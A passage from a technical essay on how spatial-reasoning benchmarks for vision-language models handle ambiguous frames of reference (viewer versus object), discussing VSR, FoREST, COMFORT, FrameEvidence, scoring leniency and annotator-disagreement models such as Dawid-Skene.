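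The disadvantage is that questions become long and unnatural. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) has to specify, in a question about how a camera moved, that "forward" means away from the first camera and "right" means the right of the first picture. Another of its questions explains how to project the line between two objects onto the ground and divide the directions into eight sectors of 45 degrees. *OmniSpatial* (2025) uses everyday wording instead, such as asking which side the students are on if you are entering the classroom. Its six annotators, at first the authors themselves, reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they had trained for the task and consulted one another about ambiguous references. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that they shared a convention, but weaker evidence that an outsider would read the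 questions the same way.

A test that always names the frame also can't show which frame a model uses when nobody names one.

### True in either frame

Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, accepted either frame of reference. They showed an annotator two photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. The annotator chose one of 71 relations to make a caption true of one photograph and false of the other. At least three more people then judged whether each caption was true of its photograph, without seeing the original label. For relations such as "left" and "in front of", Liu and colleagues told them to consider both the viewer's frame and the object's own, and to mark a caption true if it was true in either.

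One caption places a potted plant "at the right side of the bench". The plant is on the viewer's left but on the bench's right, so the label is "true". Liu and colleagues trained VisualBERT, LXMERT and ViLT on other examples from the dataset, and all three models answered "false" for this one. This is correct in the viewer's frame, but the rule counts it as an error. The wording partly supports the label, because "at the right side of the bench" resembles Levinson's "at the chair's left", which has only an intrinsic reading. But the same rule would apply to "right of the bench", which can be read in either frame.

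The rule counts a caption as true if it is true in either frame. When the frames conflict, "the plant is right of the bench" and "the plant is left of the bench" are therefore both true, and a model has to accept both to get full marks. A person who consistently uses the viewer's frame would reject one of them and be marked wrong, while a model that answers "true" without looking at the picture gets every such item right. Liu and colleagues argue that the task is well defined because a model that could work out both frames would answer everything correctly. They also argue that imposing one frame would have been difficult and would have restricted the language unnaturally. Both points are reasonable, but to get a perfect score a model must learn a labelling convention as well as understand space.

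Liu and colleagues then examined the 616 true captions about left and right. Of these, 518 (84 percent) were true only in the viewer's frame, 68 (11 percent) only in the object's frame, and 30 (5 percent) in both. An answer key based only on the viewer's frame would therefore have marked as false 68 captions that annotators had written or approved. The object's frame was more common when the caption mentioned a person (16 percent, compared with 9 percent for other captions).

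These figures also limit how many of a model's errors a difference in frame can explain. If we leave out the 30 captions that are true in both frames, a model that used the viewer's frame perfectly would get 518 of the remaining 586 right, or 88 percent. It would also get every false caption right, because those are false in both frames. ViLT scored 54 percent in an experiment on left–right captions with the same exclusion, so most of its errors must have been real mistakes. Even its answer about the potted plant is poor evidence that it used the viewer's frame, since a model close to guessing will often say "false" anyway. When Liu and colleagues first trained ViLT to predict which frame a true caption used, its score on the left–right captions rose to 59 percent.

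### Dropping disputed items

Liu and colleagues began with 12,809 items and kept the 10,972 for which at least two-thirds of the people checking agreed with the original label. They also looked at a sample of 100 items on which annotators had disagreed, and judged that about 30 contained annotation errors and the rest were ambiguous. Some of that ambiguity concerned frames, but vague words such as "near" also produced a lot of disagreement.

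A filter like this removes ambiguous items along with mistakes, but it doesn't remove all of either. Suppose three-quarters of speakers read a phrase one way and a quarter read it another way. One person writes the label and three others check it, all independently, and an item survives if at least two of the three agree with the label. The chance that an item survives with the majority's reading is

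$$0.75\,(0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25) \approx 0.633,$$

and the chance that it survives with the minority's reading is

$$0.25\,(0.25^3 + 3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75) \approx 0.039.$$

About 67 percent of these items would pass the filter, and 94 percent of those would have the majority's answer as their gold label. Anyone using the minority's reading would be marked wrong on almost all of them, and the filtered dataset would no longer show that people had disagreed. Liu and colleagues avoided the second problem by also publishing the unfiltered data.

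The filter also affects the human score used for comparison. Two new annotators matched 95.4 percent of the labels on 500 items, but those items had already passed the filter. The figure therefore measures how well people do on captions that other people mostly agree about.

### Accepting any valid answer

*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) accepts every answer that fits a valid frame. Its main test gives a language model only text. A program inserts two of 20 objects into a template to produce a sentence such as "A cat is to the right of a dog". It then uses the properties of the reference object, here the dog, to determine which frames are possible. A dog has a front, so "right" could be the viewer's or the dog's, and the sentence goes into the ambiguous split. A box has no front, but the cat could be inside or outside it. A car has a front and an inside, so it allows both kinds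 of ambiguity. A pen has neither, which leaves only the viewer's frame.

The program builds the clear split by adding phrases such as "from the dog's perspective" or "inside" until each sentence has only one reading. Sentences about pens go into both splits unchanged. The ambiguous split has 1,528 sentences and the clear split has 2,824.

If the reference object has a front, a further sentence tells the model which way it faces. The question then asks where the cat is from the camera's perspective or from the dog's, and the model chooses from left, right, front and back. Suppose the dog faces the camera and the question asks for the camera's perspective. If the original sentence used the camera's right, the answer is "right"; if it used the dog's right, the answer is "left". Both score a point. (The paper's own explanation of this example assigns the two answers to the wrong frames, which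 is an easy slip to make.)

Accuracy on the ambiguous split therefore can't show which frame a model assumed. Premsri and Kordjamshidi measure that separately, reporting the percentages of correct answers that fit the relative and intrinsic frames and leaving out items on which the two agree. They tried four prompts: one without examples, one with four examples, one whose examples included step-by-step reasoning, and one that also had the model first extract spatial details such as whose perspective a direction used. The table gives GPT-4o's results on questions from the camera's perspective. The relative-frame figures cover only reference objects that, like the dog, have a front but no usable inside, while the accuracies cover all the objects.

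| Prompt | Correct answers in the relative frame | Accuracy, ambiguous split | Accuracy, clear split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 84.3% | 95.6% | 64.2% |
| Four examples | 69.0% | 81.5% | 61.8% |
| Examples with reasoning | 41.5% | 93.2% | 78.8% |
| Reasoning and spatial details | 26.0% | 81.4% | 85.8% |

Changing only the prompt moved most of GPT-4o's correct answers from one frame to the other. Adding reasoning to the examples accounted for a large part of the shift, and extracting spatial details increased the shift further. Other models behaved differently. Qwen2-72B, for example, only went from 96.6 percent relative with the first prompt to 93.0 percent with the last.

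The two accuracy columns show a serious problem with lenient scoring. Someone choosing a prompt by its accuracy on the ambiguous split would pick the one without examples, which scores 22 points lower than the last prompt on the clear split. A model can get everything right on the ambiguous split by copying the direction word from the sentence. Whether the question asks for the camera's perspective or the dog's, the key accepts the copied word because the sentence could have been using that frame.

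Without examples, GPT-4o's answers largely fitted this pattern. For objects like the dog, 84 percent of its correct answers to questions from the camera's perspective were relative, but 78 percent of its correct answers to questions from the object's perspective were intrinsic. With the last prompt, most of its correct answers to both kinds of question were intrinsic. That looks more like a consistent reading of the sentence, even though the score on the ambiguous split was lower for the camera questions.

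### What leniency costs

Accepting more answers also makes guessing more successful. With four directions and one accepted answer, a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. With two accepted answers, it is right 50 percent of the time. If $c$ is the proportion of items on which the two frames conflict, the overall chance is

$$(1-c)\times\frac{1}{4} + c\times\frac{2}{4} = \frac{1+c}{4}.$$

If an object with a front faces each of four directions equally often, its frame and the viewer's give the same answer in one orientation out of four. So $c$ is 0.75, and guessing scores about 44 percent when either answer is accepted. Llama3-70B's 62.5 percent on camera questions about objects like the dog, without examples, is much less impressive against 44 percent than against 25. In a true/false test, accepting either answer on a conflicting item would make every response correct.

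A model that switches frames at random also loses no points. The next table gives the expected scores of four imaginary models on questions about a car parked equally often in each of the four orientations. The first three locate everything perfectly and differ only in their choice of frame. For the second column of scores, half the questions specify the viewer's frame and half the car's, but the models ignore the instruction.

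| Model | Key assumes viewer's frame | Question names frame | Either frame accepted | Conflicting items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses viewer's frame | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Always uses car's frame | 25% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin between frames | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses among four words | 25% | 25% | 44% | 25% |

Dropping conflicting items keeps the guessing rate down, but it discards three-quarters of the test and doesn't distinguish the first three models. Only the named-frame questions penalize all three for ignoring the frame, and a model that followed the instruction would score 100 percent on them.

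Reporting the assumed frame, as Premsri and Kordjamshidi do, would separate the first two models under the lenient rule. It wouldn't separate the coin-tosser from the guesser, because on conflicting items both models' correct answers would split evenly between the frames. The Llama3-70B split above, 48 percent relative and 52 percent intrinsic, could reflect random switching, a lot of guessing, or a choice that depended on the item.

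Leniency has a similar effect on the scores of image generators. Premsri and Kordjamshidi asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw their sentences and scored the images in which both objects appeared. For reference objects with a front, 72.7 percent of the images were correct when either frame was accepted, but only 53.9 percent were correct when the sentence named one. The images could have been equally good in both cases, and the second score lower only because fewer arrangements counted as correct.

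A stricter answer key requires both readings. The questions in *AlloEgo-VLM* don't specify a frame, and the gold answers give the direction from both the observer's viewpoint and the reference object's, naming the frame for each. If a model has to get both directions right, independent guesses among four words succeed only one time in 16. However, labelling both directions takes more work. The direction from the object's viewpoint was especially prone to error because it depends on which way the object faces, and people had to correct it by hand.

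### Problems in recent answer keys

Some recent work audits existing answer keys and separates wrong labels from unstated conventions. *ReSTI* (Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) audited STI-Bench, a set of 2,064 questions about position and movement in videos. Some questions didn't name a coordinate frame, and others left out the time or the object to measure. Sun and colleagues kept 652 answers and corrected 547 that were wrong for the quantity in question. They "re-contracted" another 583, replacing an unstated or invalid convention with an explicit one and calculating a new answer. They excluded the remaining 282 questions because they couldn't establish a single answer to score.

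The difference between "corrected" and "re-contracted" labels matters when judging models. If a model's answer differed from an old label that Sun and colleagues corrected, the label was wrong. If they re-contracted the label instead, the original question may have allowed both answers, so the new label doesn't show whether the model's original answer was right.

A mismatch between frames can also be an ordinary error. In one group of STI-Bench questions, the labels combined object positions from one coordinate system with camera positions from another, without converting between them. One label put a white table 9.15 metres from where it stood. That location is wrong under any reading of the question, so a model that agreed with the label would also have been wrong.

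Naming the frame in the question doesn't guarantee good labels either. The question templates in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) name the frame, and a program removes geometrically ambiguous relations before people check the questions. The reviewers still disagreed about the answers to 42 questions and about whether 42 questions could be answered, with 15 questions in both groups. By the end of the checks, the team had corrected 157 answers, rewritten 143 questions or sets of options, and removed 36 questions.

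Other faults in answer keys are unrelated to the choice of frame, so naming a viewpoint would not fix them. *ReVSI* (2026) traces inaccurate labels in VSI-Bench, a widely used video test, to noisy 3D reconstructions of the scenes. *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from another video test. The answer marked correct is that a table is sometimes not between two cartoon characters, although their positions are hard to judge for two and a half seconds of the clip.

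According to *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), the captions that models learn from have the same ambiguity about perspective. Removing the images from a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered performance by 14.80 percent on tasks that used the viewer's frame but raised it by 1.12 percent on tasks that used another frame. The paper attributes this difference to the ambiguous captions. They would explain why seeing the images didn't help on the second group of tasks, but so would an inability to tell which way people and objects are facing.

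## Tests that tell a mistake from a different frame

A single wrong answer about the ball and the car doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may have used the car's left and right, misjudged which way the car was facing, or guessed. Each of these would lead to a different pattern of answers across related questions, so asking several can often tell them apart.

### What a difference in frame predicts

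Suppose the gold labels follow the viewer's frame, and someone claims that a model missed some of them only because it used the car's frame. If so, the model should answer correctly wherever the two frames agree, and where they conflict, each wrong answer should be the one the car's frame gives. It should keep to that frame across related questions. It should also give the viewer's answer when a question names the viewer's frame, because the claim is that the model located the ball correctly and only interpreted the words differently.

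The next table lists made-up answers from three readers to "Where is the ball relative to the car?" The gold label is the answer in the viewer's frame unless the question names the car's frame, and ✗ marks answers that differ from the gold label.

| Scene | Frame named | Viewer's frame | Car's frame | Intrinsic reader | Frame-mixer | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car faces away, ball on viewer's right | none | right | right | right | right | behind ✗ |
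| Car faces away, ball on viewer's left | none | left | left | left | left | left |
| Car faces viewer, ball on near side | none | in front | in front | in front | in front | right ✗ |
| Car faces viewer, ball on viewer's right | none | right | left | left ✗ | left ✗ | left ✗ |
| Car faces viewer, ball on viewer's left | none | left | right | right ✗ | left | left |
| Car faces viewer's right, ball on viewer's right | none | right | in front | in front ✗ | right | right |
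| Car faces viewer, ball on viewer's right | viewer's | right | left | right | right | in front ✗ |
| Car faces viewer, ball on viewer's right | car's | right | left | left | right ✗ | left |

The intrinsic reader and the guesser both get three of the first six questions right, so accuracy on those questions doesn't distinguish them. But the intrinsic reader misses only questions where the two frames conflict, always answers those from the car's frame, and correctly answers both questions that name a frame. The guesser answers "behind" when the ball is to the right in both frames, which no permitted reading supports.

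Each of the frame-mixer's first six answers is true in one frame or the other, but no single frame makes all six true. When the ball moves from one side of the car to the other, the mixer calls both positions "left". The mixer also can't use the car's frame when the last question asks for it. A person who mixes frames for convenience, like the speakers Tversky and colleagues describe, would have no trouble with that question.

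Parking the car sideways distinguishes an intrinsic reader from someone who confuses left with right. Both would give the same answers on the two conflicting items where the car faces the viewer. With the car sideways, the person who confuses left with right would say "left", while the intrinsic reader would say "in front".

Readers also slip, so we need enough items to tell a slip from a change of frame. Suppose a reader with a fixed frame gives that frame's answer 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three words at random. On an item where the frames conflict, an intrinsic reader is then $0.9/0.25 = 3.6$ times as likely as a guesser to give the car's answer, and $0.9/0.033 \approx 27$ times as likely as a viewer-frame reader, who gives it only by slipping. If the slips are independent, three such answers raise these ratios to about 47 and 20,000. With yes/no questions,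 a guesser is right half the time, so three answers raise the ratio of intrinsic reader to guesser to less than six.

### COMFORT: moving a ball round a car

Lee and colleagues' COMFORT test, the source of the scene with the ball, the car and the woman, uses many positions of the ball to find a model's frame. They rendered ten kinds of reference object with a clear front, such as a horse, a bench and a laptop, and moved a basketball around each in 36 steps of 10 degrees. The woman always faces right in the picture, while the reference object faces left or right, so its axes are at right angles to the camera's.

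For every image, Lee and colleagues ask whether the basketball is left of, right of, in front of or behind the reference object. They ask each question in four versions. One names no viewpoint, and the others begin by naming the camera's, the woman's or the object's. With changes of colour, size and camera position, this gives 57,600 questions in English. In a separate set of 720 questions, they replace the reference object with a second ball, which has no front, to find out which projection a model uses.

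Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because several models answered "yes" to nearly every question. The ball is inside the accepted half-circle at 17 of the 36 steps, so a model that always says "yes" scores 47.2 percent. GLaMM scored exactly that when the question named the camera's viewpoint, yet the probability it gave to "yes" changed with the ball's position roughly as it should have.

To use that information, Lee and colleagues rescale each model's probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They then compare the rescaled value $\hat p$ with a reference curve,

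$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the ball and the exact direction of the word. The curve is 1 when the ball is exactly in front, 0.5 when it is directly to one side and 0 when it is exactly behind. The region error is the typical distance between the model's curve and the reference:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat p_i - \lambda(\theta_i)\bigr)^2}.$$

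The same answers give a different error for each frame, because $\theta$ depends on where the frame's "front" points. A model that followed the viewer's curve perfectly would have an error of 0 in the viewer's frame. In the car's frame, where the curve is shifted by 90 degrees, its error would be 0.5, or 50 on Lee and colleagues' 100-point scale. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 1 throughout the correct half-circle and 0 elsewhere answers every question correctly, but its error is still about 24 because the cosine curve has intermediate probabilities at most angles.

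The next table gives the errors of four of the nine models that Lee and colleagues tested, for questions that named no viewpoint.

| Model | Viewer's frame | Object's frame | Woman's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 15.8 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

Six of the nine models gave answers that best fitted the viewer's frame. When the reference object was a ball, the same six models' answers best fitted the reflected projection. The other three showed no clear preference and did badly even when asked whether an object was in the picture. GPT-4o's preference for the viewer's frame came mainly from "left" and "right". For "behind", its answers fitted the object's frame slightly better, with an error of 36.7 compared with 38.3 for the viewer's frame.

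None of this shows a fault in the six models, since many English speakers make the same choice. The problem appeared when Lee and colleagues specified which frame to use. GPT-4o answered 78 percent of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint, but only 53 percent from the object's and 49 percent from the woman's. XComposer2 scored 93 percent in the viewer's frame when the question named no viewpoint, and about 50 percent when told to use the object's. XComposer2 would look very capable on a test whose gold labels follow the viewer, and its score wouldn't show that it can't use another frame on request.

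XComposer2 may have scored 50 percent by guessing, but it would get the same score if it ignored the instruction and kept using the viewer's frame, because two half-circles at right angles give the same answer at 18 of the 36 steps. In that case, its region error in the object's frame would be at least 50. The actual figure averages 51 over the four relations, which fits a model that ignored the named viewpoint, though random answers give fairly similar numbers. Either way, the answers are mistakes, because the question ruled out the viewer's frame.

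Naming a viewpoint can also cause errors. When the question named the camera's viewpoint, accuracy fell by 7 points for XComposer2 and 15 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B, although both models had already been using that frame. A drop in accuracy after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use the named frame, unless the model does well when the same wording names the frame it already prefers.

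### Symmetry and opposites

COMFORT also checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In the symmetry check, a ball 40 degrees to the left of the line in front of the object is as much "in front" as a ball 40 degrees to the right, so the model should give "in front" the same probability for both. In the opposite-relation check, the probabilities for "left" and "right" should add up to 1, because a ball to the left is not to the right.

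Only the check on opposites can be used without knowing the frame of reference. Someone who judges direction by the front of a car parked sideways will give answers that aren't symmetric about the viewer's line of sight, and would fail the symmetry check without making a mistake. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by applying both checks to questions that name the camera's viewpoint.

A model can pass the symmetry check by always answering "yes", which gives an error of 0 on that check but the worst possible error, 100, on the opposites check. GPT-4o's errors on the two checks were between 13 and 17, compared with 42 to 44 for random answers. The paper's text describes GPT-4o's result on opposites as no better than random, but its figures contradict this.

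*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) gives a further reason not to treat consistency as understanding. Bhat and Yamasaki asked models for the distance between the same two objects in photographs from different viewpoints. This distance doesn't depend on the frame, so the correct answer stays the same. Many models gave stable answers, but these were often far from the true distance and hardly responded to changes in the images. The correct answer to a question about "left" or "right" often changes with the viewpoint, and a model that repeats its answer will then be wrong.

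*CVT-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter check that allows for these changes. It presents a scene from one viewpoint, asks about the same pairs of objects from imagined viewpoints all around it, and tests whether the answers could describe a single arrangement. Answers from a model that consistently uses the objects' intrinsic frame would pass such a test if the questions left the frame open and the test allowed for that frame, while answers from a model that is guessing usually would not.

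### Tamil and Hausa

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using only the four exact directions and without specifying a viewpoint. Its answers best matched the English convention, even in Tamil and Hausa, whose speakers favour other projections.

| Language | Reflected | Rotated | Translated | Speakers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 57.3 | 53.7 | reflected |
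| Tamil | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | rotated |
| Hausa | 41.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | translated |

These are region errors, so lower numbers mean a better fit. They show that a model can be consistent and still use a frame that its users would not expect. Its answers can still be valid readings, since Hausa permits the English-like use of front and back, though speakers generally favour it less and it may confuse them. A Hausa answer key based only on the preferred reading would therefore reject some permissible answers, but GPT-4o's use of the English-like frame would still mislead many Hausa speakers.

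The prompts are a weak point in this experiment. Lee and colleagues machine-translated them from English and checked them by translating them back, which can't show whether the wording sounds natural to a speaker. They suspect that the models' training has the same weakness, since developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated captions. An English caption about something "in front of" a tree may then become a Hausa caption that few Hausa speakers would write.

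### FrameEvidence: three right answers or none

COMFORT scores each answer separately. FrameEvidence, the Chinese test that Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, also scores related answers together. Each group in its reference-frame section has two to four images of a scene and three questions about the same two objects, one for each named frame. A question might take the camera's viewing direction in the first image as forward and ask which side of the chair the oven is on. The model picks one of four directions. Luo and colleagues count a group as correct only if all three answers are right:

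$$\text{joint score} = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{g=1}^{48} c_g^{\text{camera}}\,c_g^{\text{object}}\,c_g^{\text{scene}},$$

where each $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the 48 test groups, the three right answers always differ from one another. A model that located everything perfectly but always used the camera's frame would get a third of these questions right and no complete groups.

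In the results below, "examples" are worked questions placed in the prompt. The accuracy column covers all 288 test questions, half of which belong to another section about missing and added images.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on all questions | Groups correct in all three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 40.6% | 2 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2 | 48.3% | 5 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | 3 | 50.0% | 3 of 48 |
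| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 41.3% | 3 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 41.7% | 1 of 48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 34.0% | 0 of 48 |

Random guessing would get about 25 percent of the questions right and fewer than one complete group on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 28.8 to 35.4 percent after extra training on similar questions, but the model got no complete groups right before or after.

Each group contains three pairs of frames, for 144 pairs in all, and the right answers differ in every pair. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same direction for both frames in 115 pairs. We would expect this from a model that ignores the named frame, but also from one that repeats an arbitrary wrong answer. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 clearly responded to the change of frame, changing its answer in 94 pairs, but it got both answers right in only 27 of those.

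The low joint scores don't show that combining frames is an extra difficulty. Luo and colleagues kept the number of right answers for each frame fixed and calculated how many groups would be completely correct if those answers were distributed at random. For GPT-5.6, this gave about three groups with two examples and about four with three examples, and the actual numbers were five and three. A model that gets fewer than half of such questions right will rarely get all three in a group right. The joint score is most useful for exposing a model that is strong in only one frame, which could otherwise earn a respectable average.

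GPT-5.6's answers also varied between runs. When Luo and colleagues asked the same 288 questions twice, in the same order and with no examples in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed (45.5 and 45.1 percent), but 47 percent of the answers did. An apparent switch of frame between two questions may therefore just be this variation. To show that a model mixes frames, a researcher has to ask each question several times and check that the answers vary more between questions than between repeats.

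FrameEvidence has several limits. All its questions are in Chinese, and each of its 48 groups moves the joint score by two percentage points. GPT-5.6 ran at low reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 and the open models had only 32 tokens (word pieces) for their output, so the scores are for quick answers and may be well below what these models can do with more time. The reviewers who approved the gold labels could see the answers while checking them.

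The human comparison rests on one participant, who got 98.4 percent of a sample right. If a person were that accurate on every frame and made errors independently, they would get all three questions right in about 95 percent of the groups ($0.984^3 \approx 0.95$). But Luo and colleagues report no joint score for the participant and have no record of how many questions they answered. The questions seem answerable, but one person's score is not a reliable estimate of how most people would do.

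### Hard questions and missing abilities

Naming the frame removes the ambiguity, but the question can still be hard for other reasons. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, described household scenes in words alone and tested 13 models in eight languages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89 percent of English questions on simple facts right, but only 23 percent of those that required a change of viewpoint or direction. Accuracy fell by more than half for every model that could handle the simple facts.

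Native speakers who took the same kind of text-only test scored zero on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the load on working memory when all the information comes from text. People can work out what is on someone else's left, so a very low score in this format doesn't show that a model lacks that ability. It would be safer to compare models and people on the same questions and to let both sketch or make notes.

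Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Pan and colleagues also included a yes/no check of whether answers stayed consistent after a rotation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90 percent in English but 0 to 3 percent in most other languages. If the model understood rotation, its score should not depend so heavily on the language of the question, so the English score probably reflects a tendency to give the same answer every time.

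### Supplying the other frame

Another way to find the source of an error is to do part of the work for the model. *Allocentric Perceiver* (February 2026) works out the named frame with separate programs. They find the objects in the image, estimate their positions in three dimensions and judge which way the reference object faces. The system then moves the origin to the reference object and turns the axes to match it:

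$$x' = R^{\top}(x - o),$$

where $o$ is the reference object's position and the columns of $R$ point to its right, downwards and forwards. The model receives the new coordinates as text, without the image. To decide whether a bag is behind a man, it only has to check whether the bag's forward coordinate is negative.

The next table compares scores on two kinds of two-option question, one about an object's own left and one about its front. Guessing would give 50 percent in every column.

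| Model | Left, image only | Left, computed frame | Front, image only | Front, computed frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 51.3% | 59.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.8% | 63.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 36.7% | 66.8% | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 66.3% | 58.4% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | – | 74.1% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.4% | – | 81.3% | – |

Scores in the thirties are too low for guessing and suggest a systematic cause, such as using the viewer's frame. When someone faces the camera, the two frames conflict on "left" but agree on "in front", as they did for the car facing the viewer. All six models do badly on "left" and well on "front", as a model that sticks to the viewer's frame would if many of the people and objects in the images face the camera.

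The computed frame almost removed the gap between "front" and "left" for the three larger models. GPT-4o's gap, for example, fell from 14 points to less than three. This is good evidence that the viewer's frame caused many of the errors on "left". They were still errors, because the questions asked for the object's side.

Those three models still got about a third of the answers wrong. Across the six kinds of question that needed another viewpoint, the computed frame raised average accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but the best result was 50.8 percent, compared with 34 percent for guessing. The system had already chosen the frame, so a preference for the viewer's side can't directly explain the remaining errors. Some probably come from the programs, which can get an object's position or the direction a person faces wrong, and others from the model's reasoning about the coordinates.

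Including the image may still make a model revert to the viewer's frame. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the image along with the coordinates, its score on "left" fell from 52.6 to 45.7 percent. The larger Qwen model's score hardly changed, so this may be a weakness of smaller models.

Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, trained a model to draw the frame of reference on the image. The model marks the reference object and the ends of three arrows for the object's front, left and up directions. A simple program draws the arrows, and the model then answers with the drawing in view. In the first stage of training, the model learned to place the arrows using images in which the orientation of the object or person was known. About a fifth of the examples needed no arrows, so that it would learn when to leave them out. In the second stage, it practised on about 8,000 questions and received a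 reward of 1 for each correct final answer.

The drawing makes an error easier to trace. If the arrows point the wrong way, the model has misjudged the orientation. If the arrows are right but the answer is wrong, the error came from a later step. When Xiao and colleagues deliberately altered the arrows, accuracy dropped clearly, which shows that the model was using them. A correct answer beside a correct drawing would not have proved this.

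Training on more spatial questions has had less consistent effects. *Allocentric Perceiver* reports that SenseNova-SI, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained this way, rose from 36 to 62 percent on questions about which way a person is facing but stayed at 35 percent on questions about an object's own left. If it had learned to take another viewpoint in general, both should have improved. *Beyond Localization* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on questions about 360-degree images. This training recovered part of the performance lost when the viewpoint changed, but the gains depended on the task and on how the reward worked.

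*AlloEgo-VLM* trains models to answer from both the viewer's frame and the object's, and to name each frame. It measures ambiguity about the viewpoint separately from accuracy within each view. Naming the frame would have helped with the potted plant that earlier models placed on the wrong side of the bench, because the answer could then be checked in that frame.

### Errors that no frame explains

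Some errors remain even when it is clear whose viewpoint to use. In *Contextual Observer Grounding*, Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) gave models several views of a scene and a sentence spoken by someone in it, and asked them to locate what the speaker meant. Models found this difficult even when the observer was explicit, and did better when the problem was broken into steps relative to the observer.

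Models can also fail to match objects between images. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested whether models could tell how an object's position changed between two photographs taken from different places. Some mid-sized models improved a lot when the question specified which object to follow, which suggests that they had been failing to recognize it in the second photograph. GPT-4o and most other models did little better than chance, but GPT-5 was close to perfect. Newer models can therefore handle camera movement, but this task uses only the camera's view and doesn't test whether they can identify an object's own left.

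When a model prefers the viewer's frame, its answers rarely reveal whether it can use another. Many of them match the gold labels, and those that don't can be defended as a different reading of the question. Naming the frame in the question tests that defence, as tasks with one correct answer did for Tzeltal speakers. If the model succeeds in both frames, its earlier mismatch may well have been a valid alternative reading. If it answers from the viewer's frame even when the question specifies the car's, its original reading may still have been valid, but it couldn't use the car's frame.

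## Statistical models of annotators who disagree

Researchers can ask a model more questions to find out which frame it uses, but they can rarely do this with the annotators who wrote the gold labels. Usually they have only a table of who gave which answer to which item. Statistical methods can estimate the correct answers from such a table, but most assume that each item has one correct answer. Under that assumption, an annotator who consistently uses a less common frame can look like one who is guessing.

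### One true answer per item

The simplest method is majority vote, which takes the most common answer as the gold label and counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the truth may be unavailable. In their model, each item has a hidden true label, and each annotator has an error table that lists how often that person gives each answer for each true label.

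Let $y_{ij}$ be annotator $j$'s answer to item $i$, $\pi_k$ the proportion of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_j(k,l)$ the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. The probability of the whole table of answers is

$$P(y) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}).$$

For each possible true label of an item, we multiply the label's frequency by each annotator's chance of answering as they did if that label were true. We add these products over the possible labels, then multiply the sums for all the items. When we multiply the annotators' chances, we assume that their answers are independent of one another given the true label.

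Neither the true labels nor the error tables are known, so Dawid and Skene estimate them in turn. They use EM (expectation–maximization), a general procedure that Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, had set out two years earlier. A common starting point is the majority labels. Counting each annotator's answers against them gives a first set of error tables, and these give new probabilities for the true labels:

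$$P(t_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}).$$

The next round counts again, using these probabilities in place of the majority labels, and the procedure repeats until the numbers settle.

The Dawid-Skene method often improves on majority vote. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), it reduced the percentage of wrong labels on three crowdsourced datasets from 34.9 to 30.0, from 21.3 to 12.0 and from 10.3 to 7.3. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language models with different biases. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to a model that examines each tissue slide in several views, and identifies the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without gold labels. The method's assumption that each item has one true but unknown label is sensible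 there, because a tissue sample either comes from the heart or doesn't.

### Ten annotators and two frames

Suppose ten annotators say whether a ball is to the left or right of a car in 100 pictures. Seven use the viewer's frame of reference, three use the car's, and all of them apply their frame correctly. The car faces away from the viewer in 50 pictures, so the frames agree, and towards the viewer in the other 50, so they conflict.

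| Number of items | Seven annotators (viewer's frame) | Three annotators (car's frame) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | right | right | right |
| 25 | left | left | left |
| 25 | right | left | right |
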